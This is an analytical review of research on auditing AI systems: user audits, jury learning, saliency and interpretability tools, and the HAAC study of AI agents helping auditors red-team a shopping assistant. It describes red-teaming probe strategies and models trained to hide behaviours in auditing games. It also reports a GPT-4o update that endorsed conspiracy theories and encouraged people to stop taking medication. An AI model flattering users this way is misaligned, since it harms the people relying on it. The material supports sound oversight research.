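IndieLabel's users all audited the same filter. A personalised chatbot, however, changes its answers based on what it has stored or inferred about each user, so two people can send it the same probe and get different outputs. Cha argues that audits with simulated users and no memory of earlier conversations miss harms that develop through this personalisation.

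She also argues that people can react differently to the same suggestions. Someone might at first enjoy a chatbot's suggestions of food from their own culture, then find them reductive as the chatbot keeps making the same assumption. Another person from the same group might go on enjoying them. An outside auditor who saw only one of these suggestions would have no reason to flag it.

Outsiders can still find some harms of personalisation. Cha cites a test in which researchers varied users' names and found that GPT recommended *Black Panther* more often to users with names associated with Black people, and *Little Women* more often to those with names associated with women. Researchers could also simulate a long history of conversations, but not how a particular person would feel about the result. Cha offers no experiment that compares testing by outsiders with auditing by users, so it remains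 unclear how many harms only the user could find.

A user who suspects personalisation can test for it by asking the same question with the chatbot's memory turned off. If an unwanted suggestion disappears, the stored history probably contributed to it. Other people would still have trouble verifying the user's report because they would need that history.

### Whose judgement counts when auditors disagree

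Some teachers in Hawai'i said they saw no bias in the pineapple puzzle. The usual way to settle such a disagreement is to treat the majority's answer as ground truth.

Majority voting works well when the question has a definite answer and people make unrelated mistakes. If three people are each right 82% of the time, at least two of them will be right about 91% of the time. Liu and colleagues took crowdworkers' labels from an existing dataset of small pictures, and majority voting improved the labels' accuracy by about that much. Voting is also simple, and nobody has to decide whose opinion deserves more weight.

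Majority voting works badly when only a minority of judges can recognise the fault. Suppose 30% of possible judges know why a picture is offensive. One judge chosen at random has a 30% chance of flagging it. Adding judges makes the result more stable but also more likely to be wrong, since a majority of three would flag the picture about 22% of the time and a majority of 11 only 8%.

Gordon and colleagues wanted developers to choose openly whose judgments a classifier should reflect. They used 107,620 social media comments, each rated by five of 17,280 annotators. When they reduced the ratings to "toxic" or "not toxic", annotators disagreed 35.9% of the time. A classifier trained on majority labels hides that disagreement and reflects the views of whoever happened to do the labelling.

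In jury learning, the developer instead chooses the makeup of a 12-person jury, for example six women and six men, or more Black jurors for comments about race. A model predicts how each annotator in the data would rate a new comment, based on the comment's wording, the annotator's past ratings and the groups they belong to. The system draws many juries that fit the description, averages the predicted ratings within each, and takes the median jury's result as the verdict. It also reports how many juries would have decided differently.

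Eighteen moderators of online communities designed juries with this system. Compared with the annotators in the dataset, their juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White members and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members. The new juries changed 14% of the classifications. The choice of jurors therefore matters, but there was no independent standard for checking whether the new classifications were better.

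A developer could pick jurors to get the verdict they want, and Gordon and colleagues defend the method only for developers with good intentions. They point out that majority labels also depend on who is chosen to label, and that this choice usually goes unexamined. With a jury, critics can at least see the choice and argue about it.

The jurors are also predictions of real people, who never see the new comment. Drawing many juries protects against mistakes about a few jurors but not against an error that affects most of them. A developer can choose jurors only by the characteristics recorded in the data. In Hawai'i, a teacher's time on the islands seemed to matter, and a form that recorded only race and gender would have missed it. Cha adds that members of one group can reasonably disagree about what harms them, so filling a jury seat by group doesn't settle whose view it represents.

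Some disagreements are about facts and shouldn't go to a jury. ChatGPT gave the teachers an account of Captain Cook that left out his attempt to kidnap the ruling chief of Hawai'i island. Historical evidence should settle whether he tried, and Zhao and colleagues warn against presenting such omissions as differences of perspective. For a contested judgement like the siren case, Alexander and colleagues recommend keeping the dissenting explanations beside the ranking and deliberately including people from the groups concerned. A developer who sees only the ranking can't tell a trivial complaint from a serious one that few participants understood.

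### What auditing costs the auditors

The people best placed to notice a fault often have to do extra work because of it. Some of the teachers felt they had to double-check every AI answer about Hawaiian culture, which used up the time that AI was supposed to save. The community would also have to collect and maintain trusted material for the source-tracing tool the teachers wanted. Participants in these studies received some payment, such as a $40 gift card for the workshop or $3 for the crowd task, but a user who reports a fault in a product usually gets nothing.

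Auditors may also have to give up some privacy. To explain why a personalised answer was hurtful, a user might have to reveal their ethnicity, health or past conversations. Cha argues that both burdens fall most heavily on marginalised users, because a system that fits them poorly needs more correction. The teachers had a related worry that outsiders could mock or misuse Hawaiian teaching materials if they were shared. Teachers in different workshops disagreed on who should control a shared collection. One group favoured state education officials, another wanted no government involvement, and a third preferred to leave it to each school.

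Auditing hateful content exposes people to it. IndieLabel reduces the number of posts a user must rate at the start, but then directs them to posts where the filter may have missed something hateful. The people targeted by a veiled insult are often the most likely to recognise it, so relying on their experience can mean asking them to read more abuse.

This effort may lead to nothing. In an interview published by Stanford, Lam said that platforms should ideally let users from diverse communities audit a system before release and send their reports directly to developers who can change it. Users more often complain after release, and the complaints that succeed tend to be the ones that spread. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Users posted examples of ChatGPT endorsing conspiracy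 theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. The fault affected many kinds of users and was easy to show in a screenshot.

Dai and colleagues propose a system in which people report their own experiences with a particular AI system, an administrator combines the reports over time, and certain patterns trigger a response. For example, a hospital could collect doctors' reports about software that writes up their appointments. If the software often made mistakes with drugs that patients take on a schedule, the hospital could warn its doctors and tell the software company. Dai and colleagues know of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

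The trigger would have to allow for small groups. Suppose a chatbot has a million users and one in a thousand of those affected by a fault reports it. A fault that affects everyone would produce 1,000 reports, while one that affects 5,000 Hawaiian speakers would produce five. A threshold of 100 reports would miss the second fault, even though the people affected reported it at the same rate. Comparing report rates within groups could reveal it, but the administrator would have to know each user's group, and some users may not want to disclose it.

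## Does showing what a model relied on help auditors catch its errors?

Auditors who investigate only wrong answers will miss cases where a model reached the right answer through a cue that will fail elsewhere. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced an explanation method called LIME, describes a classifier that identified wolves by the snow behind them. The familiar version of the story reverses this and has the classifier recognising huskies by the snow. The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It then labelled any animal a wolf if the picture had snow or a light patch at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

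In "Why Should I Trust You?", 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning saw ten answers from a classifier that labelled pictures as wolves or huskies. Eight answers were correct, but the classifier mistook a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. Ten students trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue. The students then saw the same pictures with explanations from LIME, which marked the parts that had counted most towards each answer. Only three students then trusted the classifier, and 25 mentioned snow.

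The experiment had no comparison group, so some students might have noticed the snow on a second look even without seeing what the model relied on. The model's two errors had also given them a clue. If the researchers had shown only wolves in snow and huskies on grass, the model would have classified every picture correctly. An auditor could still expose the fault by testing a picture of a husky in snow, but would have to suspect the snow first.

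Accuracy scores can hide the same problem. In another experiment from *Why Should I Trust You?*, a classifier sorted texts about Christianity from texts about atheism with 94.0% accuracy, partly by using header information and authors' names. A version trained without many of these clues scored 88.6%. But on web pages from other sources, the first classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3% and the second's to 69.0%. Crowdworkers who saw explanations of both classifiers' answers were good at picking the one that would work better elsewhere.

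### Comparing what a person and a map mark

Saliency maps explain one picture at a time, so an auditor with thousands of pictures has to decide which maps to look at. Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2021), in *Shared Interest*, sort the pictures by comparing each map with a region that a person has marked. If G is the set of pixels the person marked and S is the set the map marked, the scores are:

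IoU = |G ∩ S| / |G ∪ S|

ground truth coverage = |G ∩ S| / |G|

saliency coverage = |G ∩ S| / |S|

Intersection over union (IoU) is the area that both the person and the map marked, divided by the total area that either marked. Ground truth coverage is the share of the person's region that the map also marked. Saliency coverage is the share of the map's region that the person also marked.

Suppose a photograph of a wolf in snow is divided into 100 squares, and a person marks the 20 that contain the wolf. A saliency map also marks 20 squares, but only one of them contains the wolf. IoU is 1 / (20 + 20 − 1), or 0.03, and both coverage scores are 1/20, or 0.05. The table compares this map (last row) with three other possible maps of the same photograph. The names in the last two columns are the ones Boggust and colleagues use.

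| What the map marks | Squares marked | On the wolf | IoU | Ground truth coverage | Saliency coverage | If the answer is right | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all of the wolf | 22 | 18 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.82 | Human aligned | Confuser |
| Only the wolf's face | 5 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 | Sufficient subset | Insufficient subset |
| The wolf and a lot of snow | 50 | 20 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 | Context dependent | Context confusion |
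| Almost only snow | 20 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Sufficient context | Distractor |

An auditor looking for correct answers that a model reached using the wrong cues would start with the "sufficient context" cases, such as one where it recognised a snowmobile by a helmet. The "confuser" cases can reveal bad labels, such as a picture labelled "moped" that the model called a "motor scooter". The coverage scores matter because IoU is fairly low whether a model relies on a wolf's face, which may be reasonable, or on the snow.

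Boggust and colleagues spent 30 minutes with a dermatologist examining a classifier that judged whether skin lesions were cancerous. The dermatologist began to trust it after seeing correct answers based on the lesions. Other groups of images showed that it often relied on surrounding skin or on artifacts that appeared only in the benign images. There were so many such cases that the dermatologist changed their mind and said, "I would discard the model." This was one person's reaction, and nobody tested whether unsorted maps would have led to the same verdict.

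The auditor can also search more interactively by marking any part of a picture. The tool then lists the categories whose saliency maps best match the marked area. When the researchers marked a man's hat, the top categories were sombrero, cowboy hat and bonnet. When they marked a hand, the tool listed cleaver, notebook and space bar, so an auditor might check whether the model can recognise those objects when nobody is holding them.

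A low score is only a reason to look closer, because people usually mark just the object in the label, even though they may need its surroundings to recognize it. Boggust and colleagues give the example of a hockey puck, which is just a round black object without the rink or a player. *GLIMPSE* (2025) describes a case where people looked at the players on a court, while a vision-language model answered correctly from the court's surface and lines, which were also good evidence.

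### Cues that nobody has pointed out

The students in the wolf experiment could see the snow in the pictures and had two errors as clues. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested explanations under harder conditions. The researchers trained classifiers to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, or name dog breeds. They gave the training pictures in one category a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. This created a spurious correlation, meaning that the cue predicted the label but had no real connection to it.

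To check that a classifier had learned the cue, the researchers added it to pictures that the classifier had placed in other categories. They counted the classifier as defective if more than 85% of its answers switched to the planted category, and as sound if fewer than 10% switched with each of the cues.

Saliency maps of the defective classifiers usually marked the hospital tag when a picture contained one. To see this, an auditor has to inspect a picture with a tag and ask about the category associated with it, but someone who doesn't suspect the tags has no reason to do either.

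Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They warned only one of two groups about possible planted cues. Some participants saw only the classifier's answers. Others also saw either saliency maps, the training pictures that had most influenced an answer, or concept scores, which estimate how much a category depends on a concept defined by example pictures. The table gives the median ratings, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

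| Participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Defective model, no warning | Defective model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations worked for people without a warning. The explanations may have had a small effect, since those people gave the defective model a median rating of 3 whichever explanation they saw, and 4 without one. But a 3 indicates doubt rather than rejection, and people who saw the influential training pictures were equally doubtful about the sound model. The median fell below the midpoint only when participants had both a warning and concept scores. An auditor with such a warning could also test the cue directly by adding it to other pictures,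 as the researchers did.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this conclusion. It proposes a way to score how well explanation methods reveal unknown cues, and argues that some methods may reveal them. But a high score doesn't show that a person using the method would notice the cue.

Pooling explanations over many inputs may help more than inspecting them one by one. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) tests an automated version of this on audio classifiers with planted cues. The program clearly identified three of the four cues that the classifiers had learned to rely on, but described the fourth, wind, only as a continuous sound. It raised no false alarms on classifiers that hadn't learned a planted cue. The test did not involve human auditors.

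### Letting people redirect the model's attention

People might learn more from an explanation if they could change it and see what happened. Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look*, using a classifier that names bird species. The classifier divides a photograph into a 7-by-7 grid and compares the squares with matching squares in similar training photographs.

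Participants saw the predicted species, five training pictures of that species, and lines connecting the squares that matched best. They then accepted or rejected the prediction. In the interactive version, they could also choose which squares the classifier should use and see whether its answer changed. The 18 participants, mostly master's and doctoral students in machine learning, made 1,400 decisions. The classifier was right on half of the pictures, so guessing would have given 50% accuracy.

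| | Fixed explanation | Interactive explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Number of decisions | 560 | 840 |
| Average accuracy | 72.68% | 73.57% |
| Accuracy when the classifier was right | 85.21% | 86.79% |
| Accuracy when the classifier was wrong | 60.13% | 59.39% |

The difference in average accuracy was not statistically significant, although a study of this size might not have detected a gain of a few points. With either version, participants accepted about 40% of the wrong answers. Every participant saw an explanation, so the experiment doesn't show whether the fixed version was better than no explanation.

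When redirecting the classifier changed a wrong answer to the correct species, participants rejected the original answer 65.43% of the time. When the wrong answer stayed the same, they rejected it only 52.55% of the time, which is close to guessing. Participants may have taken an unchanged answer as confirmation, though it is only weak evidence that the answer is correct.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest two reasons for the lack of improvement. The birds were large and centred, so the classifier's attention was usually in the right place already. The classifier also had weaknesses that better attention couldn't fix. Results might therefore be better with cluttered scenes, which they did not test.

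### Why explanations fail

A saliency map can be wrong about what the model used. Adebayo and colleagues found that maps often marked the hospital tag even for classifiers that ignored it. They measured how closely these maps resembled a map of the tag alone, on a scale where 0.5 to 0.7 is a moderate match and above 0.75 is a high one. The scores ranged from 0.41 to 0.81, depending on the method and task. An auditor who trusted such a map would report a fault that didn't exist. To avoid this, the auditor can cover the tag and see whether the model's answer changes.

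Other cues can't appear on a saliency map, however accurate it is, because the map marks only locations. It can show that the background mattered, but not whether the reason was the snow, its brightness or a blur. When Adebayo and colleagues planted a blurred background, the saliency methods did not reliably reveal it. Concept scores can in principle identify a blur, but the researchers had difficulty detecting it with them even when they tested for it specifically.

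An auditor can draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate map. The dermatologist saw that the skin classifier sometimes used the skin around a lesion, and wondered whether it was picking up subtle changes that doctors miss. This was plausible because cancerous cells can extend beyond the visible edge. But the map would look the same if the classifier had learned something irrelevant about the skin. To tell which it had learned, an auditor would need new pictures in which the surrounding skin was no longer correlated with the diagnosis.

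### Explanations in words

Language and vision-language models can also explain their answers in words. User studies from 2025 suggest that these explanations have much the same problem as saliency maps, although checking them against the picture can help.

In a small part of *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants thought aloud while answering questions with ChatGPT. They considered its explanations important for judging whether it was reliable. Yet when ChatGPT was wrong, their final answer agreed with it in nine of 13 cases. Follow-up questions rarely made a difference, and participants changed their answers in only three of 47 cases.

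Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, measured how often people notice faulty reasoning. Each of 800 crowdworkers saw one picture with a short scenario, a verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and the reasoning behind it. GPT-4V wrote the reasoning, which the researchers either left intact or edited to include one kind of error.

Participants reported an error in 69.0% of the explanations that contained a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but only 39.4% of those with a missing step. When there was no error, 15.5% of participants still reported one. Missing steps were also the most common error in the unedited reasoning of six vision-language models. This makes it harder for auditors to catch a model relying on the wrong cues. For example, a model that identified a wolf by the snow but wrote only about its ears and fur would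 have left out the detail the auditor needed.

Confident phrases such as "without doubt" reduced the odds that a participant reported an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording. People who agreed with the verdict also tended to report fewer errors. Park and colleagues take this to mean that agreement makes people less critical, but finding an error could also have made people disagree, since they answered the question about errors before saying whether they agreed.

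In *Believing without Seeing*, He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) found a way to make a model's written explanations more useful to people who can't see the picture. They score each explanation in two ways. In their example, a model wrongly answers that a photograph taken in the afternoon was taken at noon, citing the shadows and a clock on a building. The first score measures how many of the explanation's details GPT-4o can confirm in the picture, and here it was 0.50. The second measures how strongly the explanation supports the chosen answer over the alternatives. It was 0.57, because the explanation left out the time on the clock and would have fitted "afternoon" almost as well.

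Participants judged whether answers were correct without seeing the pictures. When He and colleagues showed the product of the two scores beside each explanation, accuracy rose by 11.1 percentage points and participants believed wrong answers 15.4 points less often. Much of this help comes from having another model check the picture, and that model can also make mistakes. On questions that blind and low-vision people had asked about their own photographs, the product was slightly higher for GPT-4o's wrong answers than for its right ones, though the difference was not significant.

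### Internal features of language models

Researchers with access to a model's internals can look for signs of what it is representing as it writes. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) discusses a proposed dashboard that would display these signs during a conversation and might help users notice errors. *PatchLens* (2026) tests a tool that introduces non-experts to a model's internals, but it measures what they learned and how they experienced the tool, not how many errors they caught.

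The most direct test so far, *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), used AI agents in place of people. The researchers collected language models' unexpected behaviours on ordinary prompts. For example, Gemma-3-27B misread a line of code in 26 of 30 attempts, giving the range of a random number as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the code's "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared only once in 30 attempts, which showed that the names had misled the model.

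An AI agent then had to predict whether a given edit would change a behaviour. It read the conversation, and in some conditions it could also use one of three tools that translate a model's internal activity into words or labelled features. None of the tools improved its predictions for either of the two main target models, and the result was the same with agents from three companies. The tools usually picked up both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour itself, but almost never the connection between them. For one tool, an explicit statement of a causal link appeared in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit changed the behaviour.

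These tools had helped in earlier auditing games, where researchers train a model to hide a particular behaviour and see whether an auditor can find it. Planted behaviours may be easier to detect this way than ones that arise naturally. People might also use the tools differently from AI agents. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that anyone with access to the model can make the edit and see what happens. A tool that suggested which edit to try would help an auditor more, but this test supplied the edit, so it did not measure whether the tools could do that.

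## What happens to an audit when AI agents assist the auditor?

An AI agent can suggest a probe, flag a failure in the model's answer or write up the result. This saves the auditor work, but it can also show them an opinion before they have formed their own. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) tested all three kinds of help in a system called Human-Agent Audit Collaboration (HAAC). With the agents' help, auditors' success rate more than tripled. It isn't clear how much of the rise came from better probes and how much from judging the answers differently.

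### Which tasks the agents take on

Park and colleagues started with the workflow of WeAudit, the platform for user audits, and refined it over 15 meetings with three practitioners who had audited AI systems for online retail. They divided an audit into six tasks and decided how much an AI agent should do in each.

| Task | Who does what | Agent's role |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a probe | The Scenario Generator suggests probes; the auditor sends, edits or ignores them | Assists |
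| Inspect the answer and decide what to do next | The auditor | None |
| Identify failures | The Detector flags possible failures; the auditor confirms or dismisses them | Assists |
| Write the report | The Report Generator drafts it; the auditor edits and submits it | Assists |
| Combine reports from many audits | The Synthesizer | Does the task alone |
| Decide which findings matter | Practitioners responsible for the target model | None |

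The target model was a simulated shopping assistant. An auditor chooses a product and a type of failure to look for, such as unsafe advice or invented specifications, and can also choose a kind of shopper. The Scenario Generator then suggests three probes, each with a short rationale. In one example, a shopper says that her mother can't afford her medication and asks which supplements could replace it. The probes' strategies include building a false claim into a question and comparing the answers given to different kinds of shoppers.

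When the auditor ends the conversation, the Detector reads it and identifies the type of failure, where it occurred and how serious it is. It might, for example, flag a reply claiming that a herbal supplement helps manage blood pressure. The Report Generator then drafts three or four sentences from the conversation and the Detector's verdict, so a mistake by the Detector can carry over into the report. The auditor inspects the answers without help but sees the Detector's verdict before finalising their own.

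All four agents and the shopping assistant ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. A Detector built on the same model as its target may miss the target's errors. For example, if the model wrongly classifies two medicines as safe to take together, the assistant could recommend them and the Detector could fail to flag the recommendation.

### More successes and a wider search

The main study took place in a university classroom in February 2026. The 71 participants were students on one course, most of whom had never tried to make an AI system fail. Each spent 12 minutes auditing with the three agents that work during a session and 12 minutes without them. To balance the effects of practice, 36 students had the agents first and 35 had them second.

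The mean attack success rate, the share of an auditor's probes judged to have produced a failure, was 4.0% without the agents and 14.2% with them. Thirty auditors did better with the agents, six did worse, and the other 35 had no successes with or without them. Changes for individual auditors are unreliable because each sent only about four probes per session, so a single success could raise an auditor's rate by 25 points. But a difference this large across the whole group would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.00045).

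Although the order was balanced, students who had the agents first could reuse what they had learned when they later worked alone, which would make the measured difference too small. Park and colleagues do not report results separately for each order.

Auditors also searched more widely with the agents. On average, each person tried 3.3 strategies, up from 2.5, and covered 3.1 product categories, up from 2.5. The number of failure types rose only from 2.4 to 2.6, which was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. As a group, the auditors had already tried every strategy and covered every failure type without the agents. The agents spread the existing strategies among more people, raising the median number of users per strategy from 10 to 21.5.

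Some of this increase was almost automatic. Auditors sent 25% more probes with the agents (310 compared with 248), which gave them more chances to try something different. The Scenario Generator is also instructed to use a different strategy for each of its three suggestions, so anyone who sent two from the same set would usually have tried two strategies.

### When a suggestion becomes a template

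Auditors could ignore the Scenario Generator. Thirty-three sent only its suggestions, 21 sent only their own probes, and 17 sent both. In the survey afterwards, 24 people said the suggestions had led them to consider probes they might not otherwise have thought of, while ten said their own probes were more creative or effective.

The suggestions were most useful to people who didn't know where to start. For those who already had an idea, the suggestions could become an anchor that limited what they considered next. Six participants described this effect. One said that after using a few suggestions, they began writing their own probes in a similar style. Another wondered whether seeing examples early had restricted their thinking.

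Anchoring could make a group of auditors less varied even if each person explores more. The people who tested AdaTest++ explored mostly different topics, which is a good reason to use several auditors. If all the auditors took ideas from one generator, adding more people might produce more versions of the same probes. Park and colleagues don't settle whether this happens. Counting strategies wouldn't show it, since two probes that use different strategies may still concern the same product and expose the same fault.

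### Keeping the agents' verdicts

With the agents available, the Detector flagged a failure after 275 of 310 probes. Auditors entered the same category as the Detector for 264 of those 275, and the same severity rating for 222. Of the 160 reports they submitted with the Report Generator available, 150 were its unedited drafts. The typical report grew from 16 words to 52, but the agent wrote most of the added text. One participant said of working with AI, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it".

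Auditors rated 43% of probes high or critical in severity with the agents, compared with 14% without them. The Detector may have led them to give higher ratings. But some answers may also have been more dangerous, because the tool could suggest products to ask about and was instructed to pick ones where bad advice could cause real harm.

Agreement alone doesn't prove that auditors deferred to the Detector. They may have reached the same conclusion independently, and some said it caught failures they would have missed. Others complained that it flagged harmless answers. To measure deference, researchers need to know how auditors would have judged the same answers without seeing the Detector's verdict.

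*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) made that comparison for a different task. In the study, 410 crowdworkers labelled the themes in excerpts from community conversations, such as the reasons people in New York gave for their decisions about COVID-19 vaccines. Only some of the workers saw labels suggested by a language model. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

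The crowd chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 had proposed for the New York excerpts when its suggestions were hidden, and 81% to 87% when they were visible, depending on how the screen presented them. The excerpts were the same, so the suggestions must have changed people's judgements. They also made GPT-4 look more accurate. Its average F1 score was 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones, although its answers hadn't changed.

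Themes are open to interpretation, so some of the suggested labels may have been better than the crowd's original choices. Schroeder and colleagues had no independent standard to check this. But their result shows that a majority vote doesn't protect against deference when everyone sees the same suggestion. Likewise, the judgments of five auditors who had all seen the Detector's verdict would not be independent.

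### Why were there 275 flags but only 51 successes?

HAAC's figures are hard to reconcile. The Detector flagged 275 probes, but only 51 counted as successes. If the recorded successes were correct and complete, at most 19% of the flags were right. For all the flags to be right, at least 224 failures must have gone uncounted. Yet auditors entered the same category as the Detector for nearly all the flagged answers.

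One explanation is that auditors may have recorded the type of failure a probe was aiming for, even if the assistant handled it well. The severity ratings are consistent with this. Auditors rated 133 probes high or critical, but at least 82 of those probes didn't count as successes. Without the agents, there were 35 high or critical ratings but only 11 successes. If this explanation is right, the 264 matching categories are weak evidence that auditors accepted the Detector's claim that something had gone wrong.

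The method of counting successes makes the problem worse. Park and colleagues describe success as the auditor's own verdict, but the paper's appendix shows that they used GPT-5.2 to extract it. The model read the auditor's reflection and final report and decided whether the auditor thought the assistant had failed. They instructed it not to judge the assistant's answer and to treat an ambiguous reflection as a success.

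However, most of those final reports were unedited AI drafts. The Report Generator was instructed to name the type of failure, so a draft based on a flagged answer should describe a failure. The Detector left only 35 probes unflagged, so if each report covered a different probe, at least 115 of the 150 unedited drafts concerned flagged answers. GPT-5.2 should have counted most of these drafts as successes, but it counted only 51 successes in total.

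The paper does not explain the gap. The auditors' reflections may have contradicted the drafts, or GPT-5.2 may have misread some of them. The Detector's output may also have counted as a flag when it found only a minor risk. It is also unclear from the paper how many of the 51 verdicts came from people, because a verdict could have passed from the Detector to the draft and then to GPT-5.2 without the auditor changing a word.

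### Better probes or changed judging?

If the Scenario Generator caused most of the improvement, its probes should have done much better than the ones auditors wrote for themselves in the same session. The difference was fairly small:

| Probes | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Written by auditors, without the agents | 11 of 248 | 4.4% |
| Written by auditors, with the agents available | 17 of 132 | 12.9% |
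| Suggested by the Scenario Generator | 34 of 178 | 19.1% |

The gap between the first two rows was statistically significant (p = 0.004), but the gap between the last two was not (p = 0.165). If the suggested probes had succeeded only as often as the auditors' own, the overall rate with the agents would still have been 12.9%, and about 70% of the rise would have remained.

Park and colleagues suggest that auditors learned from the suggestions and then wrote better probes, and several participants said this had happened. But the Detector and Report Generator also assessed the probes that auditors wrote themselves. Auditors could have written equally good probes in both sessions and been more willing to report a failure when an agent had already described it. The rows also compare different mixes of auditors, because each auditor chose whether to use the suggestions.

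Park and colleagues acknowledge that the rise may reflect both better probes and changes in judging. No independent judges checked the assistant's answers, so the study can't separate the two.

### Material to reason with

Park and colleagues distinguish between help that gives people material to reason with and help that does part of the reasoning for them. The Scenario Generator offers possibilities, but the auditor still has to choose one and see what happens. The Detector and Report Generator present conclusions for the auditor to approve or reject. Keeping the final decision with a person may not mean much if an agent has already done the reasoning behind it.

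The HAAC study illustrates this distinction but doesn't test it, because the three agents always appeared together. The Scenario Generator also both supplied material and shaped some auditors' thinking.

In a closer test from Google DeepMind, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025, *Human-AI Complementarity*) asked people to check the accuracy of sentences written by Gemini, with different amounts of help from an AI fact-checker. Some saw only its search results and the quotations it had selected. Others also saw its reasoning, its verdict or its confidence. The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence.

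People who saw only the search results and quotations were right 79.3% of the time on sentences that the AI fact-checker had judged correctly, compared with 71.3% for people working alone. On sentences it had misjudged, they were right 64.0% of the time, not significantly different from 61.5% for people working alone. Also showing the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 85% when the AI was right, but made people significantly less accurate than those working alone when it was wrong. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) also found that explanations made people more likely to follow an AI's recommendations, even incorrect ones.

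In a later round, when the same pool of people had more practice, the evidence no longer helped them. The fullest version of the help, which included verdicts and confidence, now reduced their accuracy. HAAC's students had only 12 minutes with the agents, so their results may not apply to someone who audits every day.

Offering people alternative answers has had mixed results. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to questions on which it had low confidence, with a short explanation of each. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 points when the model's answer was right and a non-significant 5.3 points when it was wrong. The alternatives mostly helped people adopt correct answers and did less to help them catch the incorrect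 ones an auditor needs to find.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) found that arguments for both possible answers helped people when GPT-4 was wrong, but gave no advantage overall. In a second experiment, people became more confident in GPT-4's answers after checking them online, even when the answers were incorrect. Telling an auditor to double-check the Detector may therefore not be enough.

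These results suggest that HAAC should use a more limited Detector. It could highlight the sentence about blood pressure and show the supplement's label or the shop's rules on medical claims, without saying whether the assistant had failed. The auditor would then have to compare them. This approach would be harder to use for failures such as bias or manipulation, which often can't be checked against a document.

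### What practitioners asked for

In the second study, Park and colleagues interviewed four practitioners who evaluate AI systems at or with the same e-commerce platform. Each spent about an hour trying HAAC, reading reports from the student audits and exploring a dashboard that summarised them.

The practitioners first wanted to know what the audit had covered. Ten failures involving medical products mean something different if auditors sent 12 probes on that topic than if they sent 500. The dashboard therefore included unsuccessful probes, but one practitioner wanted to see success rates immediately, without opening each category. Another asked who had taken part and what counted as a "safety" failure.

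The practitioners also disagreed about which findings to prioritize. One would report privacy and fairness problems however rare they were, while another considered severity before frequency. If the Detector had inflated the severity ratings, the second practitioner's priorities would have changed. The dashboard shows both verdicts when the Detector and the auditor disagree, but this offers little protection if auditors usually keep the Detector's verdict.

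After a fix, the practitioners wanted to replay the same conversation to see whether the failure was gone. Park and colleagues recommend saving the full sequence of probes, the context, the reason for calling the result a failure, and the versions of both the target model and the auditing agents. Even with these records, one successful replay may be weak evidence, since language models can answer the same probe differently each time. An assistant that originally failed in one run out of five would pass a single replay 80% of the time even if the fix had done nothing. It would have to pass 14 replays in a row before the chance of doing so with an ineffective fix fell below 5%.

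Finally, the practitioners wanted evaluations of the auditing agents. They asked how recently anyone had updated the Scenario Generator's strategies and whether its suggestions were becoming repetitive. One worried that generated probes tend to "converge upon averages". The Detector also needs checking, because a new version could make the target model seem better or worse even though the model hadn't changed.

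The 96% match between auditors and the Detector can't serve as this check, because auditors saw the Detector's answer first. Studies in which people judge without seeing the AI's answer give mixed results for AI judges. In *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models follow the norms of research integrity, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each agreed with the majority of three human annotators on about 91% of responses. Agreement was lowest on requests that disguised their purpose, as an auditor's probes might well do.

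In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), an AI judge agreed with one human evaluator on 80.0% of 60 test cases and with another on 73.3%. Corrected for chance, agreement was only moderate with the first (κ = 0.444) and slight with the second (κ = 0.149). *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) cites a study in which AI judges caught 45% of the defects in an agent's steps when its final answer was correct. An organisation therefore needs to test a Detector on its own product and on the kinds of probes its auditors send.

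### How a new study could separate the effects

Three quantities determine how often auditors record a failure. Let q be the share of probes that really produce one, h the share of those that the auditor records, and f the share of sound answers that the auditor wrongly records as failures. Then

recorded success rate = q·h + (1 − q)·f

A change in any of the three could produce the same rise, from 4.4% to 16.5%. The values below are invented to show this.

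| What the agents changed | q, without → with agents | h, without → with agents | f, without → with agents |
|---|---|---|---|
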